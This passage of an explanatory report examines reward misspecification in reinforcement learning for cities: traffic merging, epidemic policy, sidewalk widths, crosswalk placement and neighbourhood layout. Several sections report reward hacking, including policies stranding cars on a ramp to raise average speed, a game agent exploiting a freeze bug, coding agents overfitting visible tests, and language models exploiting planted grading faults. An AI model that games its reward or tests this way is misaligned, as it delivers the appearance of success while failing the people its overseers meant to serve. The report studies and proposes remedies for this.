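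The experiments are useful mainly for showing how a policy can do well on its reward while doing badly on the true objective. Five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose these faults themselves.

### Cars that stop on the ramp

The simulated road is a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the policy controls the acceleration of the rest. The policy receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The faulty reward replaces journey time with the average speed of all cars, which sounds like nearly the same goal.

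Policies with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed its traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose. But average journey time got much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with one kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 60 km/h. If they wait ten minutes, the highway cars drive at 80 km/h, and the ramp cars later cover their kilometre at that speed too.

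| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars wait ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 60 km/h | 0 km/h during the wait |
| Average speed | 60 km/h | 72 km/h during the wait |
| Journey time, highway cars | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Journey time, ramp cars | 60 seconds | 645 seconds |
| Average journey time | 60 seconds | 105 seconds |

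At these speeds, holding the ramp cars raises average speed as long as they make up less than a quarter of the traffic, but it lengthens the average journey once the wait exceeds 150 seconds. After that, average journey time keeps growing with the wait, but average speed during the wait stays at 72 km/h because a stopped car counts as 0 km/h however long it has been stopped.

People waiting to cross a busy road are in a similar position to the drivers on the ramp. Drivers on the road usually outnumber them, and letting them through slows everyone else. They have even less influence on a reward based on vehicle speed than the ramp drivers do, because a stopped car lowers the average speed and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb doesn't affect it.

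Another of the faulty rewards measures speed only near the merge. It also caused a sudden fall in the true score, though Pan and colleagues don't describe what the cars did. One plausible strategy is to hold cars back before the measured stretch so that the few cars on it can drive fast.

### Restrictions before the hospitals fill

The epidemic simulator is the closest match to a city plan that leaves out a public goal. It models the spread of COVID-19 through a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a five-stage scale. The reward covers public health and the economy but omits the political cost of the restrictions, which is part of the true objective.

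The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier in an outbreak than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use low and, because the outbreak never grew large, also kept the average level of restrictions low. The policy did very well by the standards of its reward, but it imposed strict rules when people could see few signs of illness. Pan and colleagues argue that this could cause public unrest.

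This result is more debatable than the one on the highway. Hardly anyone would defend leaving drivers on a ramp indefinitely, but plenty of people would accept some political trouble for fewer patients in intensive care and lighter restrictions on average. The policy counts as a failure only because the researchers gave that trouble enough weight in the true objective. Similarly, a city judging a street plan that cut collisions but reduced pedestrian use would have to decide how much each mattered before it could call the plan a success or a failure.

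### Why the failures came suddenly

In the four-goal city used earlier to illustrate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, total value fell smoothly as the system gave up pedestrian use and trade a little at a time. On the highway, the change was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a phase transition. Beyond a certain network size, the policy's behaviour changes, its reward jumps and its true score drops. One likely reason is that there is little middle ground between merging and refusing to merge. Once a network can learn to refuse, and refusing earns more reward, training switches to that strategy.

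Tests on a weak version of a system could therefore mislead. A transport department might try a small network, find that cars merge properly, and then buy a larger one that blocks the ramp. It would have had little warning from the trend in the small networks' true scores.

Two changes other than network size lowered the true score, though an engineer would normally welcome both. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the reward about the same but reduced the true score. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and its true score fell slightly.

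The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. In the epidemic simulator, a detector based on the average difference in actions scored 45%, while one based on the range of differences scored 88%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five faults tested, so a city that didn't know which fault its reward had wouldn't know which detector to trust.

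More capable systems do not always exploit a faulty measure more. *SpecBench* (2026) let AI coding agents check their programs against visible tests, then scored the programs on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The stronger agents had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had some gap.

The two results are compatible, because the coding agents also had a written specification, and the stronger ones were better at working out what the tests were for. The highway policy had only average speed to maximise, and nothing in its training indicated that average speed stood for anything else, so a larger network could only become better at raising it.

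### The faults that did no harm

The game River Raid shows most clearly why some faults did not lower the true score. The player flies a plane along a river and earns points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. One faulty reward paid the policy for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, which sounds like a poor way to score points. But larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points as well. (Some policies instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

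Whether optimising a reward does harm seems to depend on whether the easiest way to raise it also serves the true objective. Pan and colleagues measured how closely the reward and the true objective moved together across repeated runs of a policy. Optimising the reward did no harm when the correlation was very high, and did the most harm when it was negative, as with average speed on the highway. Several rewards with a clearly positive correlation still did harm, so a positive correlation is not enough to make a reward safe.

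The correlation also tended to be lower for fully trained policies than for the same policies early in training. If a city checked its reward against pedestrian counts at the start, the two might agree well, but the agreement could weaken as training continued.

A fault that seems harmless may also be one that training has not yet exploited. Giving too little weight to smooth flying did no harm in River Raid as networks grew, but in a separate test of a similar fault, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted faults in the grading of language models' answers, and in two settings the models never exploited them. The researchers suspect that the behaviour needed to exploit them was too rare for training to come across in the time available. When models did exploit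 a fault, they began at widely varying points in training.

### A penalty for leaving familiar territory

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy does well on its reward but badly on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a baseline policy to make this definition precise. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that occur under the baseline policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy does worse on the true objective than the baseline policy.

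When people drive normally, average speed is a reasonable proxy because high speeds and short journeys go together. Drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when they do. Optimisation leads the policy into this kind of unfamiliar situation because the reward can be high there even when the true objective is not.

The remedy is to reduce the reward when the policy's behaviour departs from the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies. If a combination has a share p of the time under the new policy and q under the baseline, the distance between them is

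χ² = Σ p² / q − 1

The distance is zero if the two policies behave identically, and infinite if the new policy does something the baseline never does. With r as the correlation between the reward and the true objective under the baseline, the researchers prove that

gain in true objective ≥ (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the baseline policy, in units of how much each score normally varies under it (its standard deviation).

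Suppose r is 0.8 and cars wait on the ramp 10% of the time under the baseline. A new policy doubles this to 20% and keeps everything else in proportion. The distance χ² is then 0.2² / 0.1 + 0.8² / 0.9 − 1, or about 0.11, and the term subtracted from the gain in reward is 0.2. If the reward rises by 0.3, the true objective must rise by at least (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.13. If the new policy makes cars wait 50% of the time instead, the subtracted term grows to 0.8, and the same gain in reward does not guarantee any rise in the true objective.

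In practice, no one can list every traffic situation and its frequency. A second neural network therefore learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's, and its output gives an estimate of the distance. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty based on this estimate.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the highway and epidemic simulators. The baseline policy for the highway imitated simulated human drivers, and the one for the epidemic imitated a mixture of real and invented government strategies. The table gives each method's median true score over five training runs at its best penalty strength. Scores closer to zero are better.

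| Policy | Highway merge | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2,280 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the faulty reward, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 |
| Faulty reward, penalty on unusual actions only | −1,290 | −12.20 |
| Faulty reward, penalty that also counts unusual situations | −1,150 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true objective | −930 | −2.65 |

Both policies did far worse than the baseline without a penalty, but better than the baseline with the better penalty. Penalising unusual actions alone was less effective, probably because small changes in a policy's daily actions can add up to a very different epidemic.

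In the highway simulator, the best penalised policy closed 84% of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained on the true objective, but in the epidemic simulator it closed only 21%. The best way to manage the epidemic apparently differed greatly from the baseline, so the penalty that prevented harm also ruled out most of the improvement.

The strength of the penalty mattered too. In one set of highway runs, halving it changed the median true score from −1,350 to −54,350. Scores at the stronger of these two settings varied enormously, which suggests that some of those runs had already failed. Too strong a penalty was much less dangerous. The strongest penalty in the set still gave −1,850, better than the baseline, so a city unsure of the right strength should start high.

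The researchers picked the best strength using the true score, which a city couldn't do without a measure of its true objective. It could instead estimate r from a sample. For traffic signals, this would mean scoring some ordinary hours under the existing controller on everything the city cares about, including how long pedestrians wait.

### Doing better overall while the omitted goal loses

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) repeated these tests and added a stricter method. It trains the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case across every possible true objective that has a given correlation with the reward under the baseline. A variant assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of the goals already in the reward, with unknown weights.

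That assumption is false in the epidemic simulator, where the true objective also includes political cost, weighted equally with infections. The true score is the reward minus this cost, so the published figures show how much political cost each policy caused.

| Epidemic policy | Score on the reward | Political cost | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −12.01 | 0 | −12.01 |
| Original penalty | −10.61 | 2.23 | −12.84 |
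| Original penalty, better estimate of distance | −11.06 | 0 | −11.06 |
| Worst-case method | −11.01 | 0 | −11.01 |
| Worst-case method, only the listed goals | −5.93 | 3.97 | −9.90 |

The original penalty did not prevent reward hacking here, since its true score was below the baseline's. Liu and colleagues found that the network estimating the distance had not trained for long enough. Training it longer fixed the problem in the epidemic. On the highway, longer training lowered the true score from −666 to −799, though both scores were better than the baseline's −1,004.

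The last row of the table is the most relevant to a city. This policy had the highest political cost but also the best true score, because its gains in health and the economy outweighed that cost. A guarantee about the true objective as a whole does not protect each goal within it. A signal controller could pass Laidlaw and colleagues' test while making pedestrians wait longer than before, if it saved drivers enough time. A city that wants no group to end up worse off needs a separate limit for each group.

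The worst-case method also needs tuning, because the designer must choose a value for r. Of the nine values tried on the highway, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the baseline. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result. They didn't use the true score, so the method can be tuned without a measure of the omitted goal.

### When the baseline itself neglects pedestrians

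Both methods compare the new policy with the baseline, so they are only as good as the baseline. One of the conventional controllers at the Manchester intersection made pedestrians wait an average of 196 seconds in normal traffic. A learned policy that stayed close to that controller might also make pedestrians wait more than three minutes, and this would not count as reward hacking as long as the policy's true score was no lower than the controller's.

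The penalty can also make improvement harder. Suppose a controller gives pedestrians a green light 10% of the time, and a new policy raises this to 19%, scaling everything else down in proportion. The square root of χ², on which the penalty depends, is 0.3. If the controller instead gives pedestrians a green light only 1% of the time and the new policy raises this to 10%, the increase is still nine percentage points, but the square root of χ² is about 0.9. The penalty is three times as large because the second controller gives pedestrians a green light so rarely. If it never gave them one, the penalty would be infinite. Since the reward leaves pedestrians out, nothing would offset the penalty.

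Open streets could have the opposite problem. The natural baseline for the Manhattan model is the city's application process, which may already take account of walkers, schools and local businesses. Keeping a learned plan close to the city's choices would preserve some of that. But the programme's streets scored poorly on traffic and collisions. If the streets that were best for the city as a whole tended to be worse for traffic, Witter and Rosenblatt's reward would be negatively correlated with the overall benefit to the city. It would then not be a reasonable proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and their guarantee would not apply.

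Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a faulty reward using a baseline that doesn't have to be good. They train a policy on the faulty reward, pair complete runs from it with runs from the baseline, and ask which run in each pair is better. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward from these answers. The correction mainly lowers the reward for what happened in the rejected runs, and it changes little where the reward already ranked the runs correctly. They then train a policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

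In the epidemic simulator, this method beat every rival, including the baseline penalty, by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. On the highway, it matched the best rival but did not clearly beat it. It still matched or beat the other methods when the researchers replaced the baseline with a randomly initialised policy, so a signal controller that neglects pedestrians might be good enough to serve as the baseline.

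In these tests, a program made the choices using the true objective, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people. A resident comparing two signal plans could reject the one that left people stranded at the kerb, but only if the simulation included pedestrians. The correction also depends on what the simulator's state includes. If it covers only vehicles, the network can't learn directly that residents objected to the wait at the crossing.

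## Rewards written for pedestrians: sidewalk width and crosswalk placement

The obvious fix for a reward that leaves out pedestrians is to add a term for them. Two research groups have done this for street layout as well as for traffic. One group's model sets how much of a street's width becomes sidewalk, and the other's places the crosswalks. Both systems improved the pedestrian measure in their reward, but each measure covers only part of what pedestrians want.

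### Dividing the width of a street

*A Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Control Model for Future Street Planning* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2021) simulates 29 streets in South Kensington, London. The model treats the two directions of each street as separate segments, 58 in all. Every half-hour, it divides each segment's width between sidewalk, driving lanes and parking. The simulated cars are all self-driving. The researchers expect streets that can change their layout this way to be possible within decades.

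The reward for a segment is the sum of four terms, with no weights:

reward = sidewalk share + walking speed / top walking speed + driving speed / top driving speed + parking demand / parking spaces

Ye and colleagues appear to have multiplied the published scores by 1,000, so a sidewalk that takes up half the width scores 500.

| Term | Score during training |
|---|---|
| Sidewalk share | Rose from about 480 to about 610 |
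| Walking speed | Averaged 968 to 985, depending on the traffic scenario |
| Driving speed | Averaged 648 to 696; rose on 34 segments and fell on 22 |
| Parking | Fell from about 80 to about 9 |

Between the first 50 training runs and the last 50, sidewalk share rose on all 58 segments. The average increase was 10.13 percentage points, of which 6.26 came from driving lanes and 3.87 from parking. But walking speed rose on only 13 segments, stayed the same on 44 and fell on one. The average gain on those 13 was 3.94 points out of 1,000, or about half a centimetre a second given a top walking speed of 1.2 metres a second.

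Walking speed could hardly improve, because the simulated pedestrians were already walking close to their top speed. The simulation also had very few pedestrians. In the busiest scenario, the peak pedestrian flow was 169 for the whole network, or about three per segment, whereas the researchers describe thousands of people leaving the Royal Albert Hall at once.

These changes are differences between early and late training. A policy's choices early in training are close to arbitrary, so the results don't show whether the trained policy gives pedestrians more room than they have in South Kensington now.

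A follow-up study, *Adaptive Road Configurations for Improved Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions using Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2023), has the same problem. It applied a similar model to 326 segments in central London. On the real streets, sidewalks and the strip for street furniture take up 2.28 metres of an average width of 8.5 metres, or about 27%. In the simulation, their share started at 67.8% and ended at 69.7%, so nearly all of the difference from the real streets existed before training.

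The 2023 figures are also inconsistent. The model has to keep a 3.5-metre lane open for emergency vehicles, which on a street of average width leaves at most 59% of the width for everything else. The paper reports a 15.44% rise in driving speed, but the two speeds printed beside it, 20.401 and 20.772 km/h, differ by only 1.8%. The reported 2% rise in walking speed does match its figures.

### What a width term measures

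Ye (2021), in *Spatial-Temporal Flows-Adaptive Street Layout Control Using Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a related model rewards sidewalk space because adequate sidewalks make people feel safer, make walking more comfortable and encourage street life. Width is therefore a proxy for these benefits, and its accuracy depends on how many people use the street.

Transport for London's *Pedestrian Comfort Guidance for London* (2010) measures comfort by crowding:

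crowding = people per hour / 60 / clear width in metres

Clear width is the sidewalk width left after subtracting street furniture and a margin beside walls and kerbs. Suppose a planner widens the clear width from 2 to 4 metres on both a quiet street and a busy one. On the quiet street, with 240 people an hour, crowding falls from 2 to 1 people per minute per metre of clear width, and both figures are in the guidance's most comfortable category. On the busy street, with 2,400 people an hour, it falls from 20, which the guidance classes as increasingly uncomfortable, to 10, which meets its recommended minimum level of comfort. If the two streets have the same total width, the sidewalk term in the reward rises by the same amount on both.

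The weight of sidewalk width relative to driving speed doesn't depend on the number of pedestrians either. Widening the sidewalk by ten percentage points of the street's width adds 100 points to the reward, the same as raising driving speed by 10% of its maximum. Parking aside, moving a tenth of the street from cars to sidewalk therefore raises the reward as long as traffic slows by less than about 4.7 km/h. Ye and colleagues suggest in the 2023 study that the weights could vary by time of day and location, which would help if sidewalk width counted for more where and when more people walk.

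Parking did badly even though it was in the reward. Its score fell by about 71 points, but the sidewalk score rose by about 130, so the total still went up. As printed, the parking term divides demand by the number of spaces, so removing spaces raises the score unless demand falls too. Demand fell on 56 of the 58 segments, but the simulator cancels a parking request when any segment on the car's route has too few spaces, so some of that drop may be people who couldn't park.

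Pedestrians would bear some of the losses. Ye and colleagues cite the writer Jane Jacobs's point that a row of parked cars makes people on the sidewalk feel safer by separating them from traffic. Some disabled people also need to park close to where they are going, and the British Department for Transport's guide to accessible streets, *Inclusive Mobility* (2021), has a section on accessible roadside parking. The 2021 reward treats accessible spaces like any others, and the 2023 reward has no parking term.

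### Four crosswalks instead of seven

Poudel and colleagues' system, DeCoR, deals with how pedestrians cross the road. They tested it on a simulation of a 750-metre road through a university campus in North Carolina. The road has an intersection at its western end and seven crosswalks along the rest of its length. In an average hour, 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles use the area, and about 70% of the pedestrians need to cross a road.

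In each round of training, the design policy proposes a set of crosswalks, and ten simulations test them at different levels of demand while the signal policy controls the lights. The design policy then receives this reward:

design reward = −(average arrival time) − 2 × (number of crosswalks)

Arrival time is how long a pedestrian takes to reach a crosswalk, and the reward's second term represents the cost of building and running the crosswalks. The trained policy proposed four crosswalks instead of seven, and average arrival time still fell from 89.82 seconds to 73.21.

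The existing crosswalks are badly matched to where people walk. Two of the seven serve 75% of the demand, and three others serve 2% to 5% each. DeCoR replaced the two busiest with a single crosswalk that serves 55%. It put another, which serves 27%, closer to people who had been walking east to reach a crosswalk.

Poudel and colleagues report the improvement as a 23% cut in arrival time, but the average fell by 16.61 seconds from 89.82, which is a cut of 18.5%. They apparently got their published figure of 22.68% by dividing the saving by the new average instead of the original. At the highest level of demand, 2.75 times the normal one, they divide by the original average, and their figure of 25.8% is correct.

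Arrival time covers only the walk to the crosswalk, not the whole trip. Suppose someone leaves a building for a door 300 metres to the east on the other side of the road. A crosswalk 250 metres to the east is on the way, so the trip along the road is 300 metres. A crosswalk 50 metres to the west makes it 400 metres, because the person has to double back. The reward is still higher for the western crosswalk, since it is only 50 metres away. If as many people make the return trip, the western crosswalk loses this advantage, because it is 350 metres from their starting point and the eastern one is only 50. The risk of rewarding the longer trip is greatest when most people walk in one direction, as they may before a morning class.

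The design policy also sets the width of each crosswalk, from 2 to 15 metres, but the reward has no term for width. Its four crosswalks were 12, 6, 7 and 2 metres wide. If the paper lists them in order along the road, the one that serves 55% of the demand is half as wide as the one that serves 27%. Widening the busier crosswalk would do little to raise the reward, because crowding doesn't change how long a crosswalk takes to reach.

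### When removing a crosswalk pays

The charge of 2 per crosswalk means little without a unit, and Poudel and colleagues don't give one, even in their supplement. Seconds are the likeliest reading, since they report arrival times in seconds and their published code runs the simulation in one-second steps. (The supplement lists steps of a tenth of a second. If the reward counted those, the charge would be worth only 0.2 seconds.)

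If the unit is seconds, the policy gains by removing a crosswalk whenever this adds less than 2 seconds to the average arrival time. Suppose 3% of walkers use a crosswalk, and each would take 60 seconds longer to reach the next one. Removing it adds 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 seconds to the average, so it pays. The smaller the group, the more each member can lose:

| Share of walkers using the crosswalk | People per hour | Extra time each can lose before removal stops paying |
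|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 200 seconds |
| 3% | 46 | 67 seconds |
| 5% | 77 | 40 seconds |
| 42% | 649 | 5 seconds |

The penalty for a crosswalk equals 2 seconds of walking for each of the 1,546 people who cross in an hour, or about 52 minutes in total. A city might well accept that much extra walking if everyone shared it, but might not if the same 46 people each lost a minute every day.

The published results don't show whether anyone on the campus would lose time. An average saving of 16.6 seconds could mean that everyone saves that much, or that 97% of walkers save 19 seconds and 3% lose 60. To tell the two apart, Poudel and colleagues would need to report how many people had a longer walk to a crosswalk under the new layout, and how much longer.

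The few who lose out could be the people who find a detour hardest. An extra 80 metres takes a student about a minute but could take someone with a walking frame several minutes. A little-used crosswalk might be the one outside a clinic or next to accessible parking. The Department for Transport's guide lists people who benefit from accessible streets, including wheelchair users, many older people, and anyone with small children or heavy shopping. It also reports that barriers such as crossing the road are more likely to deter people with mental health conditions from travelling.

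The demand data probably miss some of these people. Poudel and colleagues used campus Wi-Fi records to estimate where people walk, and excluded devices that appeared on fewer than three days in the month (11.81% of the total). This removes visitors, such as a patient with a single appointment. People whose phones didn't connect were never in the data. Neither group affects the average, however far they have to walk.

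In British law, indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as age or disability, at an unfair disadvantage. The Department for Transport explains that public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect different people. The law doesn't apply in North Carolina, but a British council using a system like DeCoR would need results for each group, which an average doesn't provide.

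A longer walk can also be dangerous. Everyone in the simulation goes to a crosswalk, but on a real road some people would keep crossing where the old one was. Poudel and colleagues hope that shorter arrival times will reduce unsafe crossing, but they acknowledge that DeCoR "does not explicitly model injury risk or fatalities". They also note that most pedestrian deaths on American urban roads happen away from intersections, at places with no crossing. The layout may well be safer for the majority whose walk gets shorter and could be more dangerous for a minority who lose their crosswalk, but the reward counts neither effect.

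A limit on the distance between crosswalks, or on the longest walk to one, would protect small groups, much as a maximum wait would at traffic signals. The system could still save money by merging crosswalks that are close together.

### A penalty for the longest wait

DeCoR's signal reward already gives some protection against extreme results. For pedestrians waiting at a single crosswalk, the penalty is

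penalty = e^(0.05 × longest wait in seconds × number of people waiting)

Vehicles have a similar penalty, and the system learns to keep the total low. If five people are waiting, the penalty is about 12 when the longest wait is 10 seconds and about 148 when it is 20 seconds. Because the penalty grows so steeply, the policy can't easily make up for one very long wait with many short ones.

Poudel and colleagues tested this by training signal policies with and without the exponential on the same layout. With the exponential, the longest pedestrian wait was 17.8% shorter and the longest vehicle wait was 31.8% shorter. Total waiting time also fell, by 15.1% for pedestrians and 54.6% for vehicles, so shortening the longest waits did not make everyone else wait more.

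The protection is weaker for someone waiting alone, because the penalty also increases with the number of people waiting. One person has to wait 100 seconds to produce the same penalty as a group of five whose longest wait is 20 seconds.

DeCoR gives vehicles more weight relative to pedestrians than the group's earlier system, *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, which timed signals on the same road but left its seven crosswalks in place. For equal waits at a crosswalk with traffic in two directions, the earlier reward counted one pedestrian as heavily as 1.6 vehicles, while DeCoR's counts one vehicle as heavily as 2.5 pedestrians. Poudel and colleagues explain that pedestrian queues are typically about ten times as long as vehicle queues, so the scaling keeps the two penalties similar in size. They chose the numbers by experiment,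 so the weights, like those at the Manchester intersection, are a poor guide to anyone's priorities.

### Shorter waits for pedestrians and drivers

The learned signals did very well. The table shows average waits in seconds across ten levels of demand, from 0.5 to 2.75 times the normal level.

| Control of the crosswalks | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No signals; drivers give way | 1.46 | 30.41 |
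| Signals on a fixed cycle | 5.95 | 28.37 |
| Signals timed by DeCoR | 1.26 | 9.85 |

Pedestrians waited 79% less and vehicles 65% less than with fixed timing. According to the labels on the published results, both sets of signals ran on DeCoR's layout, so the improvement comes from the timing and not from moving the crosswalks.

This is good evidence that serving pedestrians need not hurt drivers. The fixed cycle gives vehicles 46 seconds and pedestrians 16 whether or not anyone is there, so each group often waits while the other's turn goes unused. A system that responds to the people and vehicles present can use that time to serve both groups. The earlier system did this by changing the lights about five times as often as the fixed cycle.

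The road also has plenty of spare capacity, carrying 202 vehicles an hour compared with 1,714 in normal traffic at the Manchester intersection. When demand was 2.75 times normal, DeCoR's advantage for pedestrians over fixed timing shrank to 38%. A road that is full all day may have no wasted green time to share.

The campus's seven crosswalks currently have no signals. Compared with crosswalks without signals, DeCoR saved each vehicle about 20 seconds but each pedestrian only 0.2 seconds, which is well within the spread of the results. Installing it would therefore mainly benefit drivers, at least in waiting time. Their saving would probably be smaller in normal traffic, because seven of the ten demand levels were above normal and vehicle waits without signals rise sharply with demand.

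Pedestrians might gain more in safety. The earlier study counted the times a pedestrian and a driver had to negotiate who went first at crosswalks without signals. The average rose from 1.8 at half the normal demand to 28.1 at two and a half times the normal demand. With DeCoR, there were none at any level of demand. But the simulated pedestrians and drivers always obey the signals, a limitation that Poudel and colleagues acknowledge.

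A short wait also doesn't guarantee enough time to cross. The fixed cycle gives someone who has just stepped out 9 seconds to cross the 32 feet of road, which requires a walking speed of about 1.07 metres a second. DeCoR follows a green light with a short yellow and then turns every light red, but the paper doesn't give the length of this all-red period. An official British checklist, *Critical safety issues for walking wheeling and cycling*, treats a crossing as a critical safety issue if people who start at the last moment have to walk faster than 1.2 metres a second. The reward measures how long people wait, so it wouldn't reflect a crossing time that was too short.

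Compared with fixed timing, the earlier system cut average waits at normal demand from 5.9 to 2.1 seconds for pedestrians and from 31.3 to 20.8 seconds for vehicles, but crosswalks without signals did equally well for both groups. DeCoR's figures are averages over all demand levels, so the difference between 20.8 and 9.85 seconds for vehicles doesn't measure the effect of the new layout.

One of DeCoR's tests suggests how restoring a crosswalk for a small group would affect waits. Poudel and colleagues added a fifth crosswalk at the eastern end of the new layout without retraining the signals. Averaged over all levels of demand, pedestrian waits rose from 1.25 to 1.36 seconds and vehicle waits from 10.06 to 13.23. In the same test, a signal policy trained only on the four-crosswalk layout produced much longer waits, averaging 55 seconds for pedestrians and 163 for vehicles. A city that expects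 to change its crosswalks after complaints should therefore train the signals on many layouts, as DeCoR does.

If the increases were the same at normal traffic levels, the extra 3.17 seconds per vehicle would add about 11 minutes of waiting per hour across all drivers, and the extra 0.11 seconds per pedestrian would add about 3 minutes across all pedestrians. In the example above, the 46 people who lost their crosswalk walked for a combined extra 46 minutes. Ignoring construction costs, a crosswalk that saved them that walk would be worth keeping, but optimizing the design reward would remove it.

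## Neighbourhood plans: access on foot as the reward, and residents as a source of goals

Moving a crosswalk can shorten a walk, but the distance from homes to schools, shops and clinics depends on how a city uses its land. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a system to lay out land and roads with short distances as a goal. They tested it on an invented grid and on two existing communities in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. In the Beijing tests, the system kept the existing roads and homes and treated most other land as vacant. It then placed schools, hospitals, shops, offices, parks and other facilities one at a time.

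### Three scores for a plan

The reward follows the idea of the 15-minute city, in which residents can reach everyday services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. The service score covers five needs: education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. Each residential zone's score is the share of these needs that have a facility within 500 metres. A zone with a school, a clinic and a shop within that distance, but no office or recreation site, scores 0.6. The community's score is the average over all residential zones.

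Green coverage is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. The two scores make up the reward for land use, which the system receives only once the plan is complete:

land-use reward = α × service + green coverage

The weight α lets planners favour one goal over the other. A separate score for roads combines their density, their connectivity and the spacing between junctions. It penalises disconnected sections, dead ends, and segments longer than 600 metres or shorter than 100. Zheng and colleagues used this score only on the invented grid, because they left Beijing's roads unchanged.

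All three scores are proxies. At 1.2 metres a second, a person walks 500 metres in about seven minutes, so the distance limit is stricter than its name suggests. But the system measures distance in a straight line. A home 400 metres from a clinic counts as served even if a railway makes the walk two kilometres. Zones also count equally, so moving a clinic from a zone of 5,000 people to a zone of 200 can leave the score unchanged. Land left over at the end becomes open space, so an awkward corner may raise green coverage nearly as much as a planned park.

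The road score doesn't include the number of cars or pedestrians. It penalises every dead end, although a dead end can make a good play street, as in East Harlem.

### Comparison with algorithms and professional planners

The trained system beat the other automated methods on both scores in both communities. The table compares it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate plans, and with a rule that spreads facilities out.

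| Method | Huilongguan, service | Huilongguan, green | Dahongmen, service | Dahongmen, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading facilities out | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Trained system | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Eight professional planners worked on the same two communities with the same requirements. In Dahongmen, the system's plan scored 13.6% higher than the best planner's on service and 15.4% higher on green coverage. This is good evidence that the system is better at optimising these two measures, though the planners may also have cared about other things.

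To test qualities that the scores don't measure, Zheng and colleagues asked 100 designers with postgraduate-level training to choose between pairs of plans without knowing who had made them. The system's plans won all five comparisons in Huilongguan, with 57 to 85 votes out of 100. In Dahongmen, the votes were almost even, and no plan received more than 57. The researchers conclude that the designers had no clear preference in most cases.

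The blind test is limited evidence for the system alone, because the researchers present it as a test of a joint workflow in which people sketch the main ideas, the system fills in the layout and people adjust the result. The test also relied on designers' votes on drawings, and nobody asked the residents of either community.

### What the scores leave out

Neither land-use score includes cost. The system treats land occupied by existing shops and offices as empty, so the reward has no penalty for clearing them. The Beijing tests keep homes in place, so the plans don't directly displace residents, but better services could still raise rents and push poorer tenants out. Zheng and colleagues list gentrification, segregation, land ownership and public rights of way among the issues that real planning must address.

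They argue that their method can handle such constraints by blocking certain actions. That should work for land ownership, because a plot is either available or not. It would work less well for gentrification, which results from the whole plan and from later changes in rents. There may be no single school or park to block, so the system would need to forecast who would have to leave.

The researchers leave public engagement and questions of ownership and rights of way to people. People also supply the initial concepts, such as a recreation centre at a particular spot or a row of offices along a street, and the system turns each into an extra reward term. For a centre, the term is the share of nearby land blocks with the intended use. A planner can add some goals by drawing them on a map. This division of labour saves time because the trained system produces a layout in under a second, while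 designers took 50 to 100 minutes.

People also decide how many facilities the plan must contain. This decision is outside the reward, and it can matter more than where the facilities go. In one test in Huilongguan, an average of about 30% of residential blocks had a given service nearby when the plan included two facilities of each type, and 55% did when it included four. That increase is much larger than the system's advantage over the best planner in Dahongmen.

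### Turning a stated aim into targets

Zheng and colleagues' planners had to express their aims as numbers and locations. Yong, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Intelli-Planner*, use a language model to do this from a written description. The process has five steps:

1. The planner describes the aim. For the Hepingli community in Beijing, it was a green residential area with little commerce, good schools and hospitals, and a focus on children and older people.
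2. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives this aim along with residents' and workers' ages and spending levels. It returned targets of two hospitals, two clinics, two secondary schools, three primary schools and a kindergarten.
3. For other uses, the model chooses low, medium or high coverage, which the researchers define as 5%, 10% and 15% of the land. It chose high coverage for parks and low coverage for business.
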